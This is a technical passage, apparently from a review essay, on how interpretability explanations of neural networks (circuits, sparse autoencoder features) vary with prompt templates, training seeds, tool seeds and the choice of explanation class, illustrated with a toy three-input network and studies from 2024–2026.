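The bootstrap cannot show how choices that stay the same in every resample affect the result, just as more random draws could not show how the noise level affects causal tracing. Méloux and colleagues varied such choices separately. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, different ways of combining the scores and replacing the edges produced circuits for the greater-than task whose overlap with the median circuit was as low as 0.086. When they varied several choices at once in GPT-2 small, 464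 of the network's 32,491 edges appeared in at least one of 330 circuits, and only 7 appeared in more than 80% of them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a discovered circuit stays stable when the dataset changes.

### Different templates, different circuits

Resampling from a mixture of templates produces variation from both the random choice of inputs and the differences between templates. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) study these two sources separately in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*.

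To measure sampling error, the study drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task and compared the four resulting circuits, keeping the templates separate. It also introduced CEAP, a new method for scoring edges. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at every step between the altered prompt and the original, whereas CEAP weights each gradient by how much the edge's value changed in that step. Overall, the CEAP circuits overlapped at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits, and often more. Some of the earlier instability therefore came from the scoring method, which researchers can improve without changing the network.

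Wu and colleagues computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups of templates. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. None of these circuits is averaged over prompts, so sampling error cannot explain why they differ. The differences reflect variation across inputs, as measured by the scoring method.

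The two circuit studies may appear to disagree about this task, but they asked different questions.

| | Méloux and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of each circuit | Average over a dataset | A single prompt, in the comparison of templates |
| Agreement prompts | Simple pairs of singular and plural nouns, without paraphrases | Fifteen sentence patterns, each in a singular and a plural version |
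| Result for GPT-2 small | The same circuit in every resample | Two groups of circuits with almost no overlap |

A circuit that is stable for one simple kind of prompt may be useless for another. The paraphrase result for the other tasks also does not contradict Wu and colleagues, because if every paraphrased dataset contains a similar mixture of sentence patterns, the datasets' averages can agree even though individual prompts use different parts of the network.

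The templates also differ in the computation they require. In "The [nouns] said the [noun]", the last word determines whether the verb is singular. In "The [noun] next to the [nouns]", the network has to disregard the last noun and carry information forward from an earlier one. A person might call both subject-verb agreement, but it would not be surprising if the second used different edges. Wu and colleagues consider defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit.

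The paper concludes from this result that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since the supply of templates is unlimited. But many templates could share a few mechanisms. The paper's fifteen patterns fell into two main groups in GPT-2 small, and nobody knows how quickly new groups would appear with more patterns.

### What an average can hide

In the three-input network, the average effect of b is 2, but its effect on any given input is either 3 or 1. The average is more misleading for c. Changing c from −1 to +1 changes the score by ab, which is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, so the average effect is zero. A method that ranks parts by their average effect would leave c out, although c changes the score on every input. More data would not correct this, because it would only make the researcher more confident that the average is zero.

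Averaging the absolute value of each effect would reveal that c matters, giving it a score of 1, but would not show when its effect is positive. To find that out, the researcher has to split the inputs by whether a and b agree. In a language model, splitting prompts by template serves the same purpose, provided the templates match the condition that the effect depends on.

Wu and colleagues report a case in which a circuit found on one prompt favoured incorrect verb forms on another. On the prompt "The teachers the parent", the full model gave the correct verb forms 0.12 more probability than the incorrect ones, and the circuit found on that prompt gave them 0.07 more. The circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" gave them 0.22 less. The two circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.13. Steering the model with the senators circuit would have made it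 worse on the teachers prompt, but one pair of prompts does not show how common such reversals are.

Low overlap between two circuits does not by itself prove that they do different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the task and sentence structure fixed and varied only how common the words were. In the copying task, a model that sees A B C D, then other words, then A B C should produce D. The paper reports 75 circuits, three for each of five models in each of five conditions, and the circuits for rare and common words had different edges.

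They then ran the circuits on words from the other conditions. Edges that had appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range helped with the other ranges too. In every model except the smallest, a core that most of the ranges shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one range also returned different edges that did the same job. A search that removes edges one by one can keep either of two interchangeable routes, and small differences between samples may decide which. (That several explanations can fit one network equally well is a wider problem, which arises with training too.)

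Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these networks, ablations had already confirmed that the two rules used different parts, and the tests detected the difference. For the copying task in the larger study, the tests could have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy.

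This does not refute Wu and colleagues, because changing how common the words are alters a sentence less than rearranging it does. It does mean that the two groups of agreement circuits need further testing, with each template's circuit run on prompts from all the other templates. The senators example does this for one pair. If most circuits transferred well, the near-zero overlap would reflect the search more than the network.

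How much a circuit varies also depends on the units used to describe it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, in five models and six tasks. They then measured the share of each prompt's circuit made up of parts that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. The median share was 88.6% when the units were whole components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and 3.9% when they were individual neurons from the feed-forward blocks.

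One could report from the same experiment that the models work the same way on almost every prompt, or that they hardly ever do. The high figure for components is less informative than it looks, because the components were not specific to the task. Under EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. The scoring method also affected which components were in the circuit. Component circuits found by EAP-IG and another method for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Li and Subramani conclude that components are too coarse to isolate what is special about a task, and neurons too fine to give a general description of it.

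The way researchers measure a circuit's quality can also add variation. A common measure, unfaithfulness, divides the gap between circuit and network by the size of the network's response. The explanation g = 2a differs from the score by 1.5 at both (+1, +1, +1) and (+1, −1, +1). The scores at these inputs are 3.5 and 0.5, so the difference relative to the score is 0.43 in the first case and 3 in the second.

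Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. On one agreement prompt, unfaithfulness fell to 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges but reached about 80 at some other circuit sizes. Extreme values usually occurred on prompts to which the full network hardly responded. Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the total gap over all prompts by the total response, so that a few tiny denominators cannot dominate the result.

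### Repeated trials and the noise ceiling

Neuroscientists who predict brain activity have the opposite difficulty, because the same image does not produce the same response twice. They therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the largest share of the variation that any model could be expected to explain. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* describes the reasoning. When researchers repeat an experiment, part of the brain's response stays the same and the rest varies. A model that receives only the image can explain just the reproducible part.

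*CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* gives a formula for brain scans in which each person saw each image three times. The researchers take the variance between repetitions of the same image as the noise variance, and the remaining variance as signal. For an average over n repetitions, the ceiling is

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance/n)

If signal and noise have equal variance, a model can explain at most 75% of the variation in the data with three repetitions and 92% with twelve, the number that *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* uses for its repeated test images. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* notes that this ceiling depends on the variability of the test data, not on the model under test.

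Even here, as with the bank's application form, what counts as noise depends partly on what the researchers recorded. The *CNeuroMod-THINGS* team excluded images for which a participant had failed to press a button on one of the trials, since the participant might not have been paying attention. If researchers could measure attention precisely, they could count some of its effect as signal instead of noise.

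For a fixed network, the noise variance is zero and the ceiling is 100%, however many times the inputs are repeated. *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* estimates a single neuron's ceiling by showing the same stimuli 20 times and using each response to predict the average of the other 19. For a network, this prediction would be perfect, apart from rounding differences that a change of batch or machine can cause. The ceiling would be lower only if the researcher tried to predict the tokens a chatbot draws at random instead of the scores that determine their probabilities.

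The explanation g = 2a accounts for 76% of the variance of the three-input network. A model of the stimulus could explain no more than that in a brain region with a noise ceiling of 76%, but the network's remaining 24% can still be explained.

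## Randomness in training

### What the draw decides

Before training starts, software sets a network's weights to small random numbers. It then shuffles the training examples. Many training programs also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons, called a mask, at each training step and leaves all neurons on after training. The random seed fixes all these choices.

All of this randomness occurs before anyone explains the network. A coefficient of 0.5 that arose from a chance initial weight is by then as fixed as one that every seed would have produced.

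Suppose that training the three-input network with a second seed gives

f₂ = 2a + b − 0.5abc

where the first seed gave 2a + b + 0.5abc. Both scores are positive when a is +1 and negative when a is −1, so at temperature 0 the two networks give the same answer on all eight inputs. Their scores nevertheless differ by 1 on every input.

If both signs are equally likely, the average over seeds is 2a + b, and the variance over seeds is 0.25 at any given input. With the training seed in place of ε, Wang's formula therefore splits the total variance of 5.25 into 5 over inputs and 0.25 over seeds. If someone studies only the first network, the seed is fixed, so the same 0.25 counts as variance over inputs.

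If the claim is about what this training method tends to produce, 2a + b is the correct average, and the sign of the last term is noise in the ordinary sense because another run could reverse it. But 2a + b is wrong by 0.5 on every input as an explanation of the first network, and training more networks would not reduce that error.

The average is also an incomplete description of the method, because every network uses c and none computes 2a + b. A better summary is that training yields an abc term with a coefficient of size 0.5 and a random sign. Finding this out requires training networks with several seeds. Someone who trained five would get the same sign in all of them about 6% of the time, and could easily mistake the shared sign for a rule.

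### Whether seed-specific detail belongs in an explanation

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes idiographic research, which describes an individual case, from nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. He argues that interpretability is nomothetic. On this view, a network is one sample from a population, and a detail that changes with the random seed is of little use because it will not help explain other networks.

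Whether networks share features matters partly for practical reasons. Trott quotes Olah and colleagues, who wrote in 2020 that if networks learn the same features, researchers could build a "periodic table of visual features". If networks mostly learn different features, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

The case for keeping the detail is that people use one particular set of weights, not an average over seeds. In the first three-input network, when a and b are both +1, changing c from −1 to +1 raises the score by 1. An auditor who relied on 2a + b would expect no change, and one who relied on the second network would expect the score to fall by 1. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions audits that look for a hidden mechanism behind harmless behaviour. Such a mechanism matters even if no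 other seed would have produced it.

Trott accepts that purely idiographic work need not generalise. He also considers the objection that automated tools could explain every new model from scratch, and replies that researchers would still need a theory of what makes two models alike, if only to make sense of so many separate results. Another objection is that most developers do not release models trained with several seeds. Trott answers that this makes generalisation hard to study, but no less important.

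The two kinds of claim are compatible. An explanation of one network can include the abc term with its sign and, if networks trained with other seeds are available, add that the sign varies across seeds.

It is often hard to tell which details are seed-specific, because two explanations can disagree for three reasons. The networks may differ. The network may be the same, but the researchers may have trained their interpretability tool with different seeds. Or several explanations may fit the network equally well, and the researchers may have picked different ones.

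### Networks trained with different seeds

Much of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of small open language models. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty training runs and finds that language modelling is largely stable across seeds. Networks that behave similarly may still work differently inside, as the two three-input networks show.

Trott studied attention heads (separate units within the attention operation) that attend mostly to the previous token. He used nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. At 16 points during training, he calculated the average share of attention that tokens gave to their predecessors in each head. In nearly all the models, such heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps. The curves for two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99.

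The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest models, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. A head's index within its layer is arbitrary, so "layer 3, head 1" in one network does not correspond to "layer 3, head 1" in another. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not how they affected the output, so the study cannot show that heads from different seeds had the same function.

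He and colleagues measured effects on the output in five models with the GPT-2 small architecture that differed only in seed, using the indirect object identification task from the circuit studies. In each model they took the 14 most influential attention heads and tested all 16,384 possible subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. The test was an interchange intervention, which replaces a subset's activations with those from another prompt and checks whether the model's answer changes to the correct answer for that prompt. The size of the circuit is the number of heads in the smallest subset whose success rate exceeds a chosen threshold.

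All five models solved at least 98.9% of the prompts. At one threshold, each model needed two heads, and exactly one pair from its 144 heads was enough. At a stricter threshold of 95%, some models needed two heads and others three. The exhaustive test matters because, with an ordinary circuit search, sampling error or the search itself could have caused some of the disagreement.

But a count based on a threshold can make a small difference look large. With a 95% threshold, if the best pair of heads succeeds 95.1% of the time in one model and 94.9% in another, the first circuit has two heads and the second has three. In one language model, the size at this threshold went from 2 to 3 and back during the second half of training. The result therefore shows that the seed affects the circuit, but not by how much. He and colleagues found a similar spread in 30 small recurrent networks that had learned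 to track, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. Ten needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

Some differences between seeds are more obvious. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that one seed reached comparable accuracy with its specialised attention layer at layer 0 instead of layer 1. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), one of five seeds of Pythia-410M never learned indirect object identification, so there was no circuit to compare.

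*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares the attention heads that Pythia-410M uses for a copying task, and includes only the seeds that learned to copy. This is reasonable for a study of how copying works, but it means the result describes only the successful runs rather than everything the training method produces.

Networks trained with different seeds seem to agree more at a coarser scale. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) finds an "astonishing degree of universality" in the large-scale structure of small language models trained with four seeds. It also finds finer differences but does not identify their source. The amount of agreement therefore depends partly on the level of description, as it did for circuits within one network.

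Some differences are only a matter of coordinates. One network may store b in a neuron and multiply it by 1, while another stores −b and multiplies it by −1. The activations are opposite, but they contribute the same amount to the score. McCann (2026) claims in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that such differences account for much of the disagreement between seeds. An SAE trained on one Pythia-70M model did worse on another seed's activations than always predicting the average activation. After McCann rotated those activations, using a single rotation fitted on one batch, the SAE did almost as well as on the model it was trained on.

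This is a single-author preprint, and one of its other results is hard to reconcile with the claim. McCann compared SAEs trained separately on different seeds and found that their features pointed in nearly the same directions without any rotation. But he describes the rotation between seeds as essentially random, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions should have made those directions very different. McCann calls this a puzzle, so the finding needs independent replication.

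### The interpretability tool has a seed too

An SAE is itself a small network with random initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) varied only these weights. They kept the language model, the data and the order of the data the same, so none of these can explain any difference between the resulting SAEs.

Most of their SAEs rebuild an activation v as

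v̂ = D·TopK(Ev + e) + d

The encoder E gives each feature a score, TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder D adds up one direction for each feature that remains. The vectors e and d are learned constants. Since features have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose looked for the best one-to-one matching between two SAEs, once by the encoder vectors and once by the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with the same partner and the cosine similarity was above 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

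Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Given only this description, a language model could tell texts that activated the feature from texts that did not with 86.5% accuracy. The feature's cosine similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. We therefore cannot conclude that the network does not represent a feature just because an SAE lacks it. Features that appeared in more SAEs had better descriptions on average, though.

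Overlap depends on the SAE's design and training. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with more features or a larger k, and more overlap with longer training. SAEs with an older design, which uses ReLU and a penalty on large activations instead of TopK, overlapped more. This may partly explain why earlier GPT-2 studies, which used that design and fewer features, found that more than 90% of features were shared.

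*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also finds less agreement in larger SAEs. The share of matched features was 91.8% with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. The largest SAE also had twice as many features active at a time, so its size may not account for the whole drop.

*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, ICML 2026) suggests that researchers often stop training SAEs too early to get reproducible features. On a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, the SAE's reconstruction error stopped improving within 20 passes through the data. At that point, SAEs trained from different seeds were no more alike than random sets of directions.

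Liu measured this by finding, for each feature in one SAE, the highest cosine similarity with any feature in the other, and averaging these values. The average rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73. Random directions score about 0.3, because with many candidates some will be close by chance. Liu also reports the separation between the two timescales in three Pythia models.

A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that training with another seed would produce the same features. Longer training would probably remove some of the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found, but Liu's average levelled off well short of 1. Paulo and Belrose attribute the dependence on the seed to the training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve). They recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather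 than a complete list of what the model uses.

Randomness in training an interpretability tool affects every comparison between networks. If two SAEs for the same network share only 42% of their features, we would learn almost nothing about the networks from finding that SAEs for two different networks share 40%. A comparison across training seeds therefore needs a baseline in which only the tool's seed changes. The variation from a tool can be small, however. *Certified Circuits* reports that circuits for image classes overlapped by more than 0.95 across 40 seeds of its procedure.

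### Several explanations of one network

Two explanations can disagree even when both describe the same network and chance plays no part in either. The score of the first three-input network can be written as

f = 2a + b(1 + 0.5ac)

or as

f = b + a(2 + 0.5bc)

Both formulas are exact, so their residuals are zero on every input. In the first, c adjusts the effect of b, and in the second, it adjusts the effect of a. Only evidence from inside the network could favour one formula over the other, for instance a neuron that computes ac when no neuron computes bc.

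Looking inside a network does not always settle the question either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1.

They first ran every subnetwork by itself, and 85 gave the right answer every time. For each of the 85, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates (simple operations such as AND and OR) that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 536 per subnetwork, or more than 45,000 combinations of a subnetwork and an interpretation in total.

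They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and using interchange interventions to find neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network. Incompatible accounts therefore passed even though these tests involve the network's internal neurons.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network in this size comparison had exactly one. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

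The 85 circuits only had to give the right answer, not reproduce the network's exact score, so a stricter test might reject many of them. These networks are also tiny. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, but nobody can count all the circuits in a language model, and nobody knows whether the problem is better or worse there. Makou and colleagues did find interchangeable edges in language models, as described above.

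Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations can be good enough if they only have to predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. If an explanation is supposed to say how the network really works, incompatible explanations are a problem, and the tests need to be stricter. One proposal is to require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify every part it leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

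*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) similarly questions whether there is a single "correct" way to split a network's weights into parts, because so many different settings of the weights do the same thing. If a decomposition method gave the same parts with different seeds, this would suggest that they were the right ones.

Training with more seeds would not help settle the disagreement, because it concerns a single network. Running the tool with more seeds might find further explanations, but could not show which one to prefer. The only chance involved is in which explanation a researcher's search returns first.

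### Interpretable features without training

An untrained network is a useful check on how much of an explanation is due to training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. They kept the trained embeddings in some copies and randomised them in others.

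To score each feature, a language model described it from examples, then had to pick out the examples in which the highlighted tokens had activated it. Features of the random models scored about as well as those of the trained models. Both did far better than a control in which each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared.

The control suggests that an SAE can find a feature for "lion" in a network with random weights because the word still has the same embedding every time, so the later layers can respond to it consistently. More broadly, Heap and colleagues consider that random networks may preserve a sparse structure already present in text, or may amplify or create it. Their small-scale simulations gave some support to both possibilities.

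The finding is limited because the score does not capture one difference between the random and trained models. Features from the random models tended to respond to one token or a few, at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. This suggests that they were more abstract, though Heap and colleagues note that the range of tokens is not a direct measure of abstractness. A feature that responds only to the word "lion" can still score well, because its description is simple and easy to check.

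The SAEs' results on the random models were arguably correct, since those models do respond to particular tokens. The score measures how well a description fits a feature, not whether the network learned that feature, so it is weak evidence that an SAE has found what training produced. Heap and colleagues recommend using random networks as a standard control, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether SAEs beat random baselines.

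Training did not produce the features of a randomly initialised network, but they are still part of what that network computes.

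## Computation that the explanation does not model

For a given network and explanation, the residual on any input is not random. Machine learning researchers still have an established term for this kind of residual, "deterministic noise", with good reason.

### Deterministic noise

Abu-Mostafa defines the term in a lecture on overfitting, the tendency of a learner to fit accidents of its data. A learner searches a class H of candidate functions for one that approximates a target function f. If h* is the best candidate in the class, the deterministic noise is the part of f that the class cannot capture:

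f(x) − h*(x)

He says deterministic noise differs from random noise in two main ways. It depends on H, and it has a fixed value for a given x. Both differences are easy to see in the three-input network f = 2a + b + 0.5abc.

| Terms the explanation may use | Best explanation | Deterministic noise | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2a | b + 0.5abc | 24% |
| a and b | 2a + b | 0.5abc | 5% |
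| a, b and abc | 2a + b + 0.5abc | 0 | 0% |

At the input (+1, +1, +1), the network's score is always 3.5. The "noise" there is 1.5 if the explanation may use only a, 0.5 if it may also use b, and 0 if it may use abc as well.

The remainder depends on the class of explanations in real models too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports the residuals of SAEs with 8,192 features, trained on various models' representations of COCO, a dataset of captioned images. For the text model bge-base, the residual was 0.1875 when the SAE could use 32 features at a time, 0.1619 with 64 and 0.1349 with 128. For the image model DINOv2-base, it fell from 0.3919 to 0.3008 over the same range. An SAE's error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many features it has and how many it can use at once.

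Abu-Mostafa's definition refers to the best candidate in the class, and the explanation that someone has actually found may be worse. Its residual then has two parts:

f − g = (f − h*) + (h* − g)

For the researcher who looked at only two inputs and settled on g = 3.5a, the residual is b + 0.5abc − 1.5a. The terms b and 0.5abc are computation that the explanation leaves out, while −1.5a comes from the researcher's error in the coefficient of a.

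SAEs also have errors of this kind, because the encoder selects the active features in one quick step and doesn't always select the best ones. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs fixed and replaced their encoders with a slower search that adds one feature at a time. With the same number of active features, the reconstruction error fell by 15 to 25% in every configuration tested, so that part of the error came from the encoder rather than from the dictionary's limits.

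### Why a learner treats the remainder as noise

Abu-Mostafa calls the remainder noise because a learner with finite data tries to fit it, just as it would fit random error. Suppose a learner is given only a and the score, and fits a multiple of a to n randomly drawn inputs by least squares. The estimated coefficient averages 2 and has a standard error of √(1.25/n), which is 0.25 for 20 inputs. If the network were replaced by a process that returns 2a plus a random error of variance 1.25, the standard error would be the same, and it would shrink with more data in the same way.

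Someone explaining a network can do things that this learner cannot. They can run the three-input network once on each of its eight inputs, which gives a coefficient of exactly 2, whereas eight measurements with random error would leave a standard error of 0.40. They can also let the explanation use b and abc, which removes the whole remainder but would not reduce random error.

The term "noise" makes sense while researchers are fitting an explanation to a sample, because a circuit chosen from 100 prompts can easily include edges that only happened to matter on those prompts. That reason does not justify dismissing everything the finished explanation leaves out as noise.

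### Wrong models in the brain

Neuroscientists face a similar question because people and animals respond differently to the same stimulus from one trial to the next. Most models attribute this variability to noise in the nervous system or in the outside world. In *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) propose that it also comes from deterministic approximations, which the brain has to use because exact answers to complex problems are out of reach. They argue that these approximations are probably the main source of variable behaviour in complex tasks.

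Their simplest example is a politician who gets two approval ratings every week, one from a poll of 900 people and one from a poll of 100. The best estimate gives the larger poll a weight of 0.9 and the smaller one 0.1. A politician who doesn't know the sample sizes might take the plain average instead. If true approval stays at 60%, the weekly best estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and the plain average has a standard deviation of 2.6. The plain average varies more even though it uses the same two ratings and no noise has been added to the calculation.

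In the polling example, the wrong formula only amplifies the polls' sampling error, and the two formulas would agree if both polls were exact. But an approximation can also cause errors on its own. For example, suppose a program recognises handwritten digits. All the rotated versions of a 2 form a curved surface in the space of possible images, and the program approximates this surface with flat patches. A 2 that is rotated far enough lies closer to a patch for 3, so the program misclassifies it as a 3 every time.

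Someone who recorded only which digit was shown might take these errors for noise, but recording the angle as well would explain them.

Adding neurons does not reduce this kind of error. In a simulation by Beck and colleagues, a network combined visual and auditory input to locate an object. Its output neurons fired partly at random, and the effect of this randomness averaged out as the network grew. But when the network gave too much weight to the less reliable input, the resulting loss remained at every network size.

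The paper also suggests an experiment to tell the two causes apart. People would judge the speed of moving dots and of moving striped patches that carry equal information about speed. If neuronal noise limits their performance, they should be equally uncertain about both. If the limit is a poor approximation, they should do worse with the dots, which are less suited to the filters the brain is thought to use for motion. The Drugowitsch Lab (2020) has since announced a study of how suboptimal assumptions can produce variable behaviour without genuine neuronal noise.

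The comparison is limited because Beck and colleagues study approximations that the brain makes, whereas in interpretability the approximation is the researcher's explanation. A network can compute something exactly even when the explanation of it is crude.

### Swapping in the reconstruction

If SAE errors were featureless noise, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction should affect the network about as much as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Researchers compared the two on GPT-2 small in 2024, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the predictions changed:

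KL = Σ p(i) ln[p(i)/q(i)]

Here p(i) is the original probability of token i, and q(i) is its probability after the replacement. The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change. Errors of equal size can produce very different divergences. For example, the explanation g = 2a differs from the three-input network's score by 1.5 at both (+1, +1, +1) and (+1, −1, +1), but at temperature 1 the divergence is 0.05 for the first input and 0.22 for the second.

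The SAEs in this experiment rebuilt the residual stream, the running total of what the layers have added so far. Depending on the layer, the reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as a random vector at the same distance from the original. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) replicated this result in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* and note that it had puzzled the interpretability community.

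But a random direction may be too weak a baseline. The activations of GPT-2 small have 768 dimensions, so a random step of length 1 typically moves an activation by only about 0.04 along any particular direction. If the later layers respond mainly to a limited set of directions, most of the random step has little effect on them, while an SAE error of the same length along one of those directions has its full effect.

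There is some evidence that small random changes to the network's activations have little effect on its output. In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim moved real activations of GPT-2 small in random directions and found that the output hardly changed at first. This plateau did not appear around activations drawn from a normal distribution. He suggests that the network suppresses small disturbances spread over many features, though he warns that there may be trivial explanations. Directions drawn without regard to the distribution of real activations had especially little effect, and he considered them a poor baseline.

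In the same post, he compared random directions with steps from one real activation towards another. A step from x towards another activation y has the direction y − x, so it also removes part of x. Lee and Heimersheim found that this removal had a considerable effect of its own, so they instead used the direction y − z, where y and z were two unrelated activations. They got much the same results when y and z were random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Heimersheim later added a note to his post saying he was less confident in its results on directions.

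The SAE errors stood out less when compared with these new baselines. At layer 6, they changed the predictions about as much as the baseline did, but at other layers the two often differed more. Engels, Smith and Tegmark somewhat overstate the result when they write in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the effect disappears with a better baseline. In his 2024 post on the same experiments, Daniel Lee leaves open whether the remaining differences come from the baseline, the SAE or the layers.

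The new baselines remove most of the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but they don't show that the errors are noise. SAE errors still affect the predictions much more than random vectors with no preferred direction. If activations are sums of feature directions, as SAEs assume, then the difference between two activations is also made of features, so an SAE error at layer 6 disturbs the network about as much as a mixture of meaningful features from other texts with the same length as the error.

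The length of an error can also be misleading. End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the network's predictions as well as to use few features. They generally leave large errors in the activation, but these errors have little effect on the predictions. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened these errors, the divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. Checking whether an SAE has left out anything important therefore requires looking at an error's effect as well as its length.

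### Predicting the error from the activation

Anyone who has an SAE can compute its errors exactly. Engels and colleagues examined whether linear functions of the activation, which are much simpler than the SAE, can predict those errors. They fitted the functions to 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tested them on another 97,000.

The linear functions predicted 70 to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the error. The paper gives this range for every combination it tested, but its comparison of layers shows lower values in the first few and last few layers. The functions predicted 15 to 72% of the variance in the error vector itself, which the abstract summarizes as about half. If the error were noise unrelated to the activation, both figures would have been about zero.

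Larger SAEs also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues could predict the size of a large SAE's error on a token fairly well by multiplying a small SAE's error by a constant. The predictions became less accurate as the difference in size between the two SAEs grew.

The three-input network shows how such a split works. The residual of g = 2a is b + 0.5abc. A linear function of a, b and c can predict b, which accounts for 1 of the 1.25 in variance, or 80%. It cannot predict any of 0.5abc. Engels and colleagues call the corresponding parts of an SAE's error linear and nonlinear error. If B is the best linear function for predicting the error from the activation x, then

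linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = x − SAE(x) − Bx

Predicting the size of the error is a different task from predicting the error itself. In the three-input example, the squared residual is 1.25 + ac, and no linear function of a, b and c predicts any of its variation. With real SAEs, by contrast, the size of the error was easier to predict than the error vector.

### What linear and nonlinear error may contain

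To explain these results, Engels and colleagues propose that an SAE's error has three sources:

error = features not yet learned + dense part + error introduced by the SAE

The dense part is anything in the activation that is not a combination of a few directions. The introduced error comes from features that the SAE has learned slightly wrong or assigned the wrong strength. The paper suggests that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense part, while the nonlinear error consists mostly of introduced error. If so, much of the nonlinear error, like the term −1.5a, would be a fault in the explanation rather than something missing from it.

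They tested the idea on artificial activations whose composition they knew. They used an SAE's reconstructions as the activations, removed some of the SAE's features, and added Gaussian noise either to the activations, to imitate the dense part, or to the SAE's output, to imitate introduced error. Their estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of the introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the output. But the method did not work on sums of random vectors, so it depends on some structure that the artificial activations shared with real ones.

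The method also assumes that no linear function can predict any of the introduced error. This assumption can fail, as in the example of −1.5a, which is an error but also a linear function of a. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the method would then overestimate the dense part and underestimate the introduced error.

Two other experiments found modest differences between linear and nonlinear error in real models. New SAEs trained on each part left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59% for the nonlinear error. The features for the linear error also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. These results fit the idea that the linear error contains more of the missing features, but they don't show that the nonlinear error contains none.

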